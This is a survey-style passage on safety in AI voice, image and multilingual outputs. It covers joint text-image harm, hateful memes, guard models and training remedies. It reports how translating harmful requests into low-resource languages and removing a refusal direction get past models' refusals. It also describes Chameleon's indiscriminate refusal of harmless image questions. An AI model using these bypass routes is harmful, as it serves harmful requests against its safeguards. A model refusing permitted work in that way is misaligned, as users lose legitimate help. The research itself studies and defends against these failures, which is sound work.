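Some of OpenAI's rules for voice models concern sound alone, including whose voice the model may use. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally answered in a voice like the user's without being asked. OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices made with actors and added a classifier that stops the output if the voice departs from the chosen one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 96% of the English outputs it flagged were real deviations. By 2026 this seems to have been less of a problem. Testers of GPT-Live found that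 the model already complied with the policy on voice cloning and impersonation, so OpenAI concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

OpenAI also decided in 2024 to apply a stricter rule to speech than to text. It restricted erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o because such speech might be "more evocative or harmful" than the same content in text. However, it enforced the rule with a filter that read a transcript of the user's request and blocked the output if the request contained erotic or violent language. A filter like this would probably let through a request for a bedtime story in a menacing whisper, because the request contains no violent words.

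For music, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material and built filters to block outputs containing music. During the first limited release of the voice mode, it also told the model not to sing at all. The ban was easy to enforce, but it ruled out lullabies and folk songs that aren't under copyright.

Emotional manipulation is harder to define. In 2024, OpenAI measured how far GPT-4o's voice shifted political opinions among more than 3,800 people. Its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with humans. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text, but it used different methods, so the ratings don't show that speech persuades less. Attachment may be the more serious concern. Early testers told GPT-4o things like "This is our last day together", and GPT-Live-1 later scored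 lowest on emotional reliance when tested on prompts from real conversations.

The model's tone of voice can also convey something different from its words. When the user in Kim and colleagues' study asked for a therapist or a daily check-in, gpt-realtime's replies became shorter, faster, quieter and lower in pitch than at the start. Kim and colleagues had looked for a voice that grew warmer and found the opposite. It is unclear whether this discourages dependence or just sounds cold to someone in distress.

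### Judging speech by its sound

Nearly all safety scores for speech come from judge models that read text. A judge model that takes audio could in principle catch a threatening tone, and *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested how well audio models do this. The study created 24,000 dialogues from 100 harmless spoken ones by replacing one turn at a time with an unsafe version, in eight categories and at five levels of severity. Each judge model rated every dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), using the audio, a transcript or both.

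Their measure of sensitivity is based on the least detectable level of harm. If s₀ is the average score of the harmless dialogues and sᵢ the average at severity i, then

Sensitivity = min (s₀ − sᵢ), for i from 1 to 5

If a judge's scores average 0.90 for harmless dialogues and 0.85 for the highest-scoring unsafe level (invented figures), its sensitivity is the difference, 0.05. A second measure is whether the judge ranks the five levels in the right order. The two goals can conflict. Instructions that made a judge sensitive tended to make it distinguish less clearly between levels, while instructions that improved the ranking left it less responsive to mild harm.

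Ivry and Watanabe found that audio adds information the transcript lacks, but giving a judge both didn't always help. For some models the text dominated, and for others the two sources interfered with each other. When the researchers regenerated harmless turns with the speech synthesis software, without changing the words, the judges rated the dialogues slightly safer, by 0.014 to 0.031.

This benchmark can't show whether a judge would catch harm conveyed only by tone, because each unsafe turn differs in wording as well as delivery. Other results are discouraging. The best model tested by Wang and colleagues could tell whether a speaker sounded angry or neutral 64.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% for human annotators. Savoldi and colleagues had their judge read transcripts because audio judges still performed poorly.

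People are good at recognizing openly unsafe dialogue. Ivry and Watanabe's human raters caught 97.2% of the unsafe examples, though they also flagged 15.3% of the harmless ones. Subtler qualities of a voice are harder to judge. When two of Microsoft's safety testers rated how warm gpt-realtime sounded in 30 clips, their scores agreed only weakly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.13 (1 is perfect agreement). A developer who wanted to train a judge to recognize a manipulative tone would first need listeners who agree on what that tone sounds like.

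## Harm that arises only when text and media are combined

An answer can do harm even though its words are harmless and its picture or tone of voice is harmless too. Let h(t) be the harm that a text t would do alone, h(m) the harm that a picture or sound m would do alone, and h(t, m) the harm of the two together. Joint harm means that

h(t, m) > max(h(t), h(m))

A developer who checks text and media separately sets a harm limit L and delivers any answer whose text harm h(t) and media harm h(m) are both below L. The combined harm h(t, m) can still be above L, because neither check measures it.

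### Correct advice beside the wrong mushroom

Suppose a user wants to pick wild paddy straw mushrooms, an edible species, and asks how to cook them. The model correctly says to clean them, halve them and fry them until tender. But it illustrates the answer with a realistic picture of a death cap, a deadly mushroom that foragers have mistaken for the paddy straw and whose poison isn't destroyed by cooking. The user takes the picture into the woods and picks the mushrooms that match it.

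The text is correct, and the picture would be useful in a field guide. The harm depends on how they are paired:

| | Picture of a paddy straw mushroom | Picture of a death cap |
|---|---|---|
| "Fry these until tender" | Helpful | Possibly fatal |
| "Never eat these" | Wrong, but costs only a meal | Helpful |

Making the separate text and image checks stricter wouldn't solve this. To block the fatal answer, the text check would have to reject correct cooking advice, or the image check would have to reject every picture of a death cap, including the one beside the warning. Refusal training doesn't help either, because the user asked for nothing harmful. The picture may have come from a vague prompt that the language model sent to the image generator, such as "wild mushrooms in grass".

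### Four kinds of joint harm

The picture of the death cap does harm because it shows which mushroom to pick, a detail the text leaves vague. A picture can identify a person in the same way. A story about an unnamed teacher who steals from pupils becomes an accusation against a particular person when a recognizable face appears beside it.

A picture can also serve as false proof. Readers may take a written claim that a dam has burst for a rumor, and a picture of a flooded street for an illustration, but the two together look like news. A single file may contain both the text and the false proof, as in the fake records that Zhu and colleagues asked image generators to make.

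A caption can turn a neutral picture into an insult. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love the way you smell today" written over a picture of a skunk. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator, gives a crueler example, in which the words "image of a pig" accompany a picture of a person from a marginalized group.

In speech, the tone of voice can reverse the words. A voice model could say "Of course you should ask for help" so mockingly that the listener decides not to, and the transcript would look like good advice. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured how much a transcript loses. They used mutual information:

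MI(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether a sentence is sarcastic, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after a model receives X, either the transcript or the recording. Recordings gave roughly ten times as much information as transcripts about sarcasm and emotion, but only 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question. The ratio for sarcasm may be smaller in ordinary conversation, because the sarcastic lines came from television comedies, where actors probably exaggerate, and the models got one sentence at a time without context.

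Text and a synthetic voice can together cause harm that neither would cause alone. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (Li, Nayak and Coler, 2026) varied the speed, pitch and loudness of generated speech. Human listeners relied mainly on loudness to recognize sarcasm, while an audio model gave more weight to speed.

Giving a judge model the recording may not be enough. In *CLASH* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues altered recordings of Mandarin dialogue and asked Qwen3-Omni whether the speaker was sarcastic. With the original recordings, the model ranked a sarcastic line above a sincere one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reducing the variation in pitch and loudness lowered this only to 69%, but making the words hard to understand lowered it to 55%, so the model was mostly judging the words. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models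 did reasonably well with tone alone but largely ignored it once they had the text.

### Hateful memes

Most of the evidence on harm that arises only when text and pictures are combined comes from AI models classifying memes made by people. This evidence measures how well classifiers recognize such harm, but not how often generative models produce it.

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a dataset of 10,000 memes for this purpose. They removed memes with slurs, since a slur is hateful without any picture. For each hateful meme, they then looked for a replacement picture that would make it harmless, such as roses instead of the skunk, and a replacement text that would do the same, such as "skunks have a very particular smell". If both exist, the hate depends on the combination. Such memes make up 40% of the test set. Another 10% are hateful in the text or picture alone, and the remaining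 half are harmless.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.7% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Average of separate text and picture scores | 63.2% |
| Best joint model | 69.5% |
| People | 84.7% |

The third row comes closest to a system with two separate checks, and it was barely better than reading the text alone.

Newer models do better on this dataset, but the improvement does not always hold on other memes. Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, report 74.2% accuracy for GPT-5-mini. They also made their own memes by adapting 500 templates to each of ten groups, such as Muslims, women and immigrants. On these, the model's accuracy fell to 58.4%. Two thirds of the new memes are hateful, so labelling every one hateful would have scored 66.7%. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a larger one might do better. An adjustment learned from 500 of the new memes raised the accuracy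 of Qwen3-VL, an open model, from 54.8% to 76.1% on the rest.

### Safe things drawn together

Joint harm can also arise within a single picture. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of things that are each safe to draw but unsafe together. For example, a syringe and white powder are each harmless, but a picture of both suggests drug use. They collected 51 such pairs and wrote 5,851 prompts that combine them. They then used a classifier they had trained to check whether each picture contained both things and whether it was unsafe.

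| Image generator | Drew both things | Safe, among pictures with both |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 14.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 74.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT Image 2 (510 prompts) | 87.8% | 4.2% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 0.9% |

The oldest model produced the fewest unsafe combinations mainly because it often failed to draw both things. When a model did draw both, the result was nearly always unsafe.

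This is less serious than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the prompts to bring out the harmful meaning, so the table is little evidence of what happens when someone wants a syringe and some powder for a chemistry lesson. Some of the pairs are also debatable, such as one that treats a child in an arcade as underage gambling.

Stable Diffusion's own filter caught none of these pictures, and the best filter that checked only the picture caught 52.9%. A filter that checked only the prompt caught 83.1%, probably because the prompts spelled out much of the meaning. Adding the best picture filter raised this to 92.1%. But the published accuracy and precision imply that the prompt filter, whether used alone or with the picture filter, also flagged about 35% of the harmless pictures. The picture filter alone flagged about 1%.

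Training a filter on known combinations helps it less with new ones. Zhang and colleagues retrained two picture filters on half of their data. The filters caught 90.6% and 84.9% of the unsafe pictures when the test used different prompts for the same pairs, but 68.3% and 69.9% when it used pairs they had never seen. This is a problem for any list of forbidden combinations, since a new meme can quickly make a new pair offensive.

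### Illustrated answers

The mushroom answer is an example of interleaved output, in which a model alternates text and pictures. Safety tests for such answers are scarce. *Interleaved Scene Graphs for Text-and-Image Generation Evaluation* (Chen, Chen et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark of 1,150 requests, including how-to questions such as how to make egg fried rice. It scores the order of text and pictures, the content of each part, and the quality of the whole. *Holistic Evaluation for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation* (2024) scores text quality, picture quality, consistency between pictures, the match between text and pictures, and helpfulness. Neither includes a safety score, so an answer that pictured a death cap would lose some points for a poor match between text and picture, much as it would for a harmless error such as picturing the wrong frying pan.

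The safety benchmarks, by contrast, rarely test outputs that combine text and pictures. Every task that Lee and colleagues set asks the model for either text or a picture, never both. Peng and colleagues combine harmless pictures with harmless questions in the request, but the model answers in text. An exception is *UnifiedAttack* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which screened 495 requests for whether a picture would add harm and found that current models can produce text and pictures that are harmful together.

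Accidental mismatches may matter more than deliberate ones for ordinary users. In 2024 tests by Chen and colleagues, the best unified model scored 2.96 for overall quality, while systems that joined a language model to a separate image generator averaged 6.26. In the joined systems, though, the image generator may not receive the earlier pictures, in which case it can't keep new ones consistent with them. Newer models are surely better, but it is unknown how often the remaining mismatches are dangerous.

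### What a check on the whole answer needs

A joint check needs all the text and pictures in the order the user will see them, and enough knowledge to detect the problem. For the mushroom answer, it has to distinguish a death cap from a paddy straw mushroom, which experienced foragers sometimes get wrong. While developing Imagen 3, Google used a classifier that takes both text and picture because, as its pig example illustrates, the two can be harmless separately but harmful together. But that classifier compared one picture with one caption, and a recipe may have eight parts.

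The check also causes delay, because it can't finish until the last part of the answer exists. A developer could hold back the whole answer until then, or check each picture against the text so far and release it if it passes. The second option is faster, but a later caption can turn an approved picture into an insult. Speech released early has a similar problem, because the listener hears the start of a sentence before its tone becomes clear.

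Pictures also increase the computation each check requires. Bhaskar and colleagues count 180 text tokens and 576 image tokens for one meme, so including the picture roughly quadruples the judge's input. Giving the judge 32 worked examples beforehand raised the total to 21,268 tokens but improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

Joint checks also make mistakes about harmless content. The models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested often flagged memes that criticize hatred, because those memes mention the same groups as hateful memes and use similar language. Separate checks also have this problem, and a joint check could correct some of their errors. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) gave about 500 memes to GPT-4o mini, which refused to analyze 144 of them. Some of the refused memes were harmless, including a popular one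 of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. When they sent the 144 pictures without the text, the model refused 72. They attributed the other 72 refusals to the text, but they never sent the text alone, so the combination may have caused some of them.

Selvanayagam and Kurti suggest using quick separate checks to approve obviously safe content and reserving the joint check for doubtful cases. That would save time and might reduce over-refusal, but it would miss most joint harm because the text and the media can each look obviously safe on their own, as a recipe and a picture of a mushroom do.

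### Whether separate checks are enough

*Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) gives some support to the objection that joint harm is too rare to justify all this. For each of 9,895 memes, its dataset records the smallest change that would reverse the label, for example from hateful to harmless. The change was to the text alone in 76% of cases, the picture alone in 19%, and both in only 5%.

The 5% is not the rate of joint harm, because the dataset can count a meme as a picture case even when the harm also depends on the text. One such meme puts "you can hide but you can't run" over a picture of an elderly woman. It got that label because a younger woman would make it harmless, but the insult also needs the sentence. The 40% in the Hateful Memes test set is no better as an estimate, because Kiela and colleagues chose that proportion. Neither figure comes from answers that AI models wrote and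 illustrated.

If joint harm is rare, checking every illustrated answer for it would mostly block harmless answers. Suppose that 100 of every million illustrated answers are jointly harmful, and that a joint check catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones (all invented figures). The check would block 90 harmful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 111 harmless answers for each harmful one. Now suppose the developer checks only the 20,000 answers in which the user might eat, swallow or wire something according to the picture, and that all 100 harmful answers are among them. The check would still block 90 harmful answers but only 199 harmless ones, or about two for each harmful one.

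Insults and false proof are harder to limit to a few subjects, so a check aimed at particular subjects would miss many of them. But a developer who checks text and media separately for most answers could still check them together when a picture shows wild mushrooms, pills or wiring.

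## What uneven safety across languages suggests about uneven safety across outputs

Before researchers compared a model's text with its images, they found that a chatbot could refuse a harmful request in English and then answer the same request in Bengali. They have since looked for the cause inside the models and tried several remedies. Research on uneven safety across languages is therefore further along than research on images and speech, and it may help predict how the newer research will develop.

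### What researchers found in 2023

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine other languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that most developers use for training. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, while low-resource languages, in this study Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each make up less than 0.1%. Software translated the models' answers back into English, and GPT-4 labelled each one safe, unsafe or invalid, meaning irrelevant or incoherent.

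| Unsafe rate | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

In Bengali, the rates were 28.25% for ChatGPT and 12.7% for GPT-4. Bengali is called "low-resource" because relatively little text on the web is in Bengali, but it has about 285 million native speakers who could be affected.

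Deng and colleagues also found that GPT-4's average unsafe rate over the nine languages was 5.96%, but a user who tried every language would have got an unsafe answer to 27.30% of the requests. If failures in different languages were independent, that figure would be above 42%. So a request that gets an unsafe answer in one language is more likely to get one in others, but trying every language still gets the user many more unsafe answers.

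*All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models and also found that safety training in English carried over partly to other languages, but that those languages still needed their own training. The hardest requests sound harmless but lead to physical injury, and a model needs some common sense to recognize them.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The gap is still wide in small open models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sent 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages to three models:

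| Harmful requests refused | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |

The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they hadn't simply stopped functioning there. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found even larger differences in a bigger Qwen model, which complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

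Commercial models differ in how their safety changes across languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini's unsafe rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly safer in Yoruba than in English, though both models are now old.

The January 2026 report by Ma and colleagues covers newer models and 18 languages, but its multilingual part tests how well models judge other people's content rather than whether they refuse. On general harms, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 for judging requests in every language (1 is perfect). On rules specific to one region, its score ranged from 0.74 in Japanese to 0.91 in Arabic and Portuguese, and the other models did much worse. The regional tests aren't translations of each other, so some may be harder than others. None of the 18 languages is as poorly resourced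 as Yoruba or Tajik.

In the report's most striking result about language, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers under one jailbreak attack 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. Chinese training data is plentiful, so a shortage of it can't fully explain the gap.

Developers publish little that would settle the matter. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash of −3.1% in text safety and +0.1% in multilingual safety. A minus apparently means fewer violations, since Google describes the new model as safer overall. If so, safety improved in the main text test but not in the multilingual one. In the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, both figures changed by about 0.1%. A Hausa speaker can't work out from changes like these how often the model fails in Hausa.

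Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that the language gap in safety research was growing. They also checked the reports on 24 leading models, and only 5 described both safety training and safety testing in several languages. They warn that an average over many languages can hide a very bad result in one of them.

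### Why refusals weaken

The simplest explanation for uneven safety across languages is a lack of safety data. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found no examples about self-harm or sexual content originally written in the African languages they studied. Translated data can also be poor. In one dataset, the Hausa portion fell below the quality threshold its creators had set, while the Swahili portion passed easily. Since both came from the same process, better Hausa data was probably achievable.

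Weak comprehension is another possible cause, though it can either raise or lower the measured unsafe rate. A model that half understands a request may miss the harm in it, or may produce nonsense that a judge labels safe. Aya 101, an open multilingual model, had an unsafe rate 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, which *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* attributes to its very poor Yoruba. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) describes the same problem with open-ended safety tests in general. Show-o similarly gave harmless answers to requests it couldn't read.

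Refusals may also depend on the words and letters used in the harmful requests the model saw in training. Yong and colleagues report that a model may refuse a request in one script and answer it in another. Tajik, which is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet, may be an example. Sending Ivanova's Tajik requests to the same model in Persian would show how much the alphabet matters.

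### One refusal direction for many languages

A model could have a separate refusal mechanism for each language or one for all of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. When they removed a refusal direction computed from English requests, the models largely stopped refusing in other languages too. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance with harmful requests near or above 90% across the languages. Adding the English direction increased refusals. In Gemma, compliance fell to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

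So the mechanism is largely shared, but it is unclear why harmful requests in some languages don't trigger it. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, but their measure of separation fits this only loosely. For Llama, separation was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% of those in German.

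Aziz and colleagues have a better explanation for many of the failures. They gave each request a harmfulness score, which measures how far its activations point along a direction learned from ten high-resource languages. The score still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones in the low-resource languages, and in most languages it did so for more than 85% of random pairs. But the harmful requests scored lower overall than they did in high-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. If harmful requests score about 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, and harmless ones score about 2 and 1 (all invented figures), the model would fail to refuse the harmful Swahili requests even though they still score well above the harmless ones.

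This probably doesn't apply to the languages with the least data. Ivanova found that harmful and harmless requests were barely separated in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English direction reduced compliance only to 41% and 43%, and directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect, even in the same language. If the model almost never refuses in a language, there may be no refusal behavior in that language from which to compute a direction.

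### What has narrowed the gap

Fine-tuning on safety data in other languages helps make a model safer. Deng and colleagues had a language model generate safety examples in several languages and fine-tuned ChatGPT on them. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell by 6.24 percentage points for plain requests and by 20.92 points for requests combined with a jailbreak. The fine-tuned model was also less useful, a common side effect of safety training.

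Preference training can use English as the reference for other languages. *MPO* (2025) measures how much more strongly a model favors a safe answer than an unsafe one. This margin is smaller in low-resource languages and partly tracks the model's safety in them, so the method trains the model to bring their margins closer to that of its dominant language. Preference training without such a correction may widen the gap. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful outputs by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

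Aziz and colleagues steered the model without retraining it. They trained a small classifier on the model's activations in high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier classified a request as harmful, the software added the harmfulness direction, and otherwise removed it. Refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%. The target-language examples mattered most for Llama, which without them distinguished harmful from harmless requests less well than before the intervention. In Qwen, most of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier identified as harmful but the model still answered.

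### Where the parallel holds

The first similarity is that safety training is concentrated in one language, English, and in one type of output, text. This describes open unified models well, but ChatGPT less well because it has picture filters.

Even for open models, the shortage in image generation differs from the shortage in low-resource languages. A model has been trained on little Tajik of any sort, so it is often bad at Tajik as well as unsafe in it. BAGEL and Janus-Pro have been trained on a vast number of pictures and draw well, but nobody trained them to refuse harmful image requests. This combination is more dangerous because a lack of skill no longer limits the harm.

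The second similarity is a partly shared internal representation. The evidence for this is direct across languages, because a refusal direction found in German also changes refusals in Korean. It is weaker for images, because only some of the facts edited in text appeared in the generated images, and nobody has yet shown that a refusal direction works in a unified model when it generates images.

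### Where it breaks down

A request translated from English into Swahili has the same content, so a difference in refusals is hard to excuse. A picture of a wound and a sentence about it don't convey the same content, so a difference in safety between image and text outputs isn't automatically a failure, though a difference between languages nearly always is.

The language studies also change the language of both the request and the answer. Someone who asks in Yoruba gets a reply in Yoruba, so the results mix the effect of the input language with that of the output language. A user who wants a picture, however, can ask for it in English. The low harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues found arise while the model reads an unfamiliar language, and there is no obvious reason for an English request to score lower just because it asks for a drawing.

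Finally, a model replying in Tajik is still producing text, so it can write a refusal, unlike a model in forced image mode or a separate image decoder.

### What this predicts for pictures and speech

Speech is the output most like another language, since a model can refuse aloud in the same words it would write. The language results suggest that refusals will mostly carry over to speech if the underlying model is well trained, and that training on a modest number of spoken safety examples would restore much of what is lost. The speech results so far are consistent with this. The language results don't help with a menacing tone or a cloned voice, since translating a sentence doesn't add either.

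Greater ability may narrow the safety gap between languages, because a model that learns more Yoruba should also get better at recognizing harmful requests in Yoruba. The same may not hold for images, because an image generator that gets better at drawing may just carry out more of the harmful requests it receives, as Google's did in *FVH-Bench*.

Yong and colleagues report in their survey that training a model to be less toxic or less biased transfers between languages better than training it to refuse. If the same holds for images, text training should make a model's images milder more readily than it makes the model refuse to produce them. That would match what Poppi and colleagues saw when they strengthened a safety direction.

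A simpler form of the remedy by Aziz and colleagues might also work for pictures. Software could read the harmfulness score while the model processes a drawing request, and stop the model before it starts drawing if the score is too high. The threshold would still need adjusting with a few dozen drawing requests, because the instruction to draw may shift the scores. A model like Janus-Pro, which had little safety training in text, may not have a good enough score to use.

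## Training one set of norms for all outputs or a separate set for each

Adding safety examples in more languages narrowed the gap between languages, so an obvious remedy for images and speech is to include them in safety training. A developer can train the backbone, or a single guard model around it, to apply the same norms to every output. Alternatively, the developer can leave the text training unchanged and modify only the component that generates images or speech.

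### Training the backbone for text and pictures

A shared backbone can learn to decline picture requests in words, or to draw something milder. Declining in words is easier to teach because the training examples are ordinary text. Aerni and colleagues trained Janus-Pro to do this on a small scale, using requests for pictures of feet. This training helps only if the software lets the model answer a picture request in words.

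Recent safety data for multimodal models contains only text answers, so it would need extending to cover image and audio outputs. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), for example, has 53,101 requests that combine text and images. For each request, the researchers collected answers from nine models and chose a better and a worse one for preference training.

The model could also reason about the policy before it chooses a form of output. *SafeGRPO* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason about safety. Fixed rules reward a well-formed answer, a consistent safety label and behaviour that matches the label. A unified model could learn in the same way to label a request before deciding whether to generate an image, but SafeGRPO used only models that output text. The closest example in a product is the thinking mode of OpenAI's Images 2.0, where a reasoning model makes harmful requests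 safer before the image generator starts.

Reinforcement learning on images from unified models has so far aimed to make the images better. *AlphaGRPO* (2026) breaks each request into simple questions and has another model answer them about the image. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* instead rewards the model when it assigns a high probability to the original prompt given its image. Either reward could include a safety question, such as whether anyone in the image is bleeding. Nobody seems to have published a version that rewards safety in both text and images.

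Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, came closest to training both at once. They applied preference training to Janus-Pro, using 1,300 pairs of written answers to questions about images and 288 pairs of pictures. They wanted better outputs rather than safer ones, but the method is the same. For each pair, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β · Δ)

Here Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better output and away from the worse one, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. Before training, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.693.

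Training on the written answers alone raised their score by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 6 and didn't harm the pictures. Training on the pictures alone achieved almost nothing and ended with a loss of 0.691. When Rao and Rachuri trained on both with equal weight, the gain in text disappeared. A picture has 576 tokens and the written answers had about 30 to 100, so in the larger model the gradient from the pictures was about 14 times as large on the shared parameters. The direction of the combined update differed by only about 4 degrees from that of an update on the pictures alone. Giving the text about 92% of the weight prevented this loss of performance, but the remaining gains were at most 0.04 and could be due to chance.

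Refusals are short too, so mixing them with examples of safe pictures would probably cause the same imbalance. The failure to improve pictures may be less relevant to safety. Most of the picture pairs contrasted a real photograph with a generated one, and a clothed figure and a naked one might be easier for the model to tell apart. There were also fewer than a quarter as many picture pairs as text pairs. Still, *VCE* (2025) reports that applying preference training directly to safe token-by-token image generation can be unstable.

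### One guard model for every medium

A guard model works as a filter, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model that produces the content. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one for text, images, video and audio. The researchers collected more than 210,000 labelled examples, had larger models write an explanation for each label, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on these examples. OmniGuard returns a verdict, the rules that the content breaks and an explanation. Training with explanations instead of labels alone improved its scores by 1.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the medium, but writing out the explanation makes every check slower.

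Zhu and colleagues tested whether the training carries over between media by leaving out one medium at a time. The scores are F1, which combines the share of unsafe items the guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct (100 is perfect).

| Medium tested | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
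| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

These losses are small. On images, Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 56.3 in the main test before any guard training, so OmniGuard seems to have learned a lot about unsafe images without seeing any labelled ones. But the training data always included something similar to the medium left out. Video consists of images, and part of the audio test consists of written prompts that a speech generator read aloud. Leaving out images and video together would be a harder test.

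Using one guard for every modality doesn't guarantee a consistent standard either. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general models and guards. On one group of unsafe requests, the larger version of OmniGuard caught 95% in audio, 93% in images, 86% in text and only 26% in video. When a request combined text with an image, it caught 44%. When the text and image were each harmless but unsafe together, it caught only 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which isn't a dedicated guard, caught 71%. The tests covered only users' requests, so a guard might do better or worse on a model's outputs.

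Wang and colleagues also trained their own guards on text, images and audio, but not video, and then tested them on video. The harmless requests in the table pair an innocent video with wording typical of attacks.

| Model | Unsafe video requests caught | Harmless video requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 13% → 46% | 16% → 37% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15% → 51% | 12% → 74% |

Both guards caught more than three times as many unsafe videos as before, but they also raised many more false alarms. Caution seems to transfer between media at least as easily as the ability to recognize harm. The false alarms were limited to suspicious wording, since both guards still passed at least 98% of ordinary questions about videos. MiMo-V2.5, a large general model without guard training, had the best overall score in the benchmark at 91.9, compared with 86.0 for OmniGuard.

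### What Chameleon's caution costs

Chameleon, an early unified model from Meta, is extremely cautious. Peng and colleagues rated 99.3% of its responses safe, the highest share of any model they tested. It refused at least 93% of the harmful requests in each of the four tasks that ask questions about images. But it scored only 0.245 on MMBench, a test of harmless questions about images, compared with 0.838 for BAGEL and 0.878 for GPT-4o.

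Peng and colleagues call this "Indiscriminate Refusal", which is probably right, though a model that interprets pictures poorly would also score low on MMBench. Chameleon also didn't refuse all types of requests equally. It refused only 45.6% of the harmful text requests, and its MMLU exam score of 50.8% was about the same as Janus-Pro's and Show-o2's. It seems to have been especially likely to refuse requests that came with a picture, which is a difference in inputs.

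Chameleon's 99.3% safety score, the best in a benchmark for unified models, covers only text output because its image generation was unavailable for the test. GPT-4o, whose image generation was also unavailable, was safe on 94.6% of the same tasks and far more useful, so a high safety score doesn't require giving up as much usefulness as Chameleon did.

A developer who trains one backbone to refuse harmful requests in text, image and audio outputs should watch for excessive refusal. Yousaf and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem in multimodal systems, where a subtle detail of an image may be the only sign that a request is harmless.

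### Retraining the part that draws

Separate training began with models that only make images. In late 2024, AlignGuard applied preference training to diffusion models, using pairs of harmful and safe images. It trained a small add-on for each kind of harm, then merged the add-ons into one.

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, left the diffusion network alone and retrained the text encoder. They used 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts and minimized

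L_safe − λ · L_unsafe

where each L is the average distance that retraining moves the encodings of those prompts, and λ sets the balance. Safe prompts stay near their old encodings while unsafe ones move far away, so the generator no longer receives a usable description of the unsafe scene. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this removed 98.7% to 99.4% of the exposed body parts that a detector had counted in pictures from four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts. SafeGen, which retrains the diffusion network, removed 88.6% to 97.9%. Hu and colleagues report only a minor effect on pictures from safe prompts, but they tested nothing except sexual content. In a generator like Qwen-Image, whose encoder can also write, this retraining could change text too if the same copy did both jobs.

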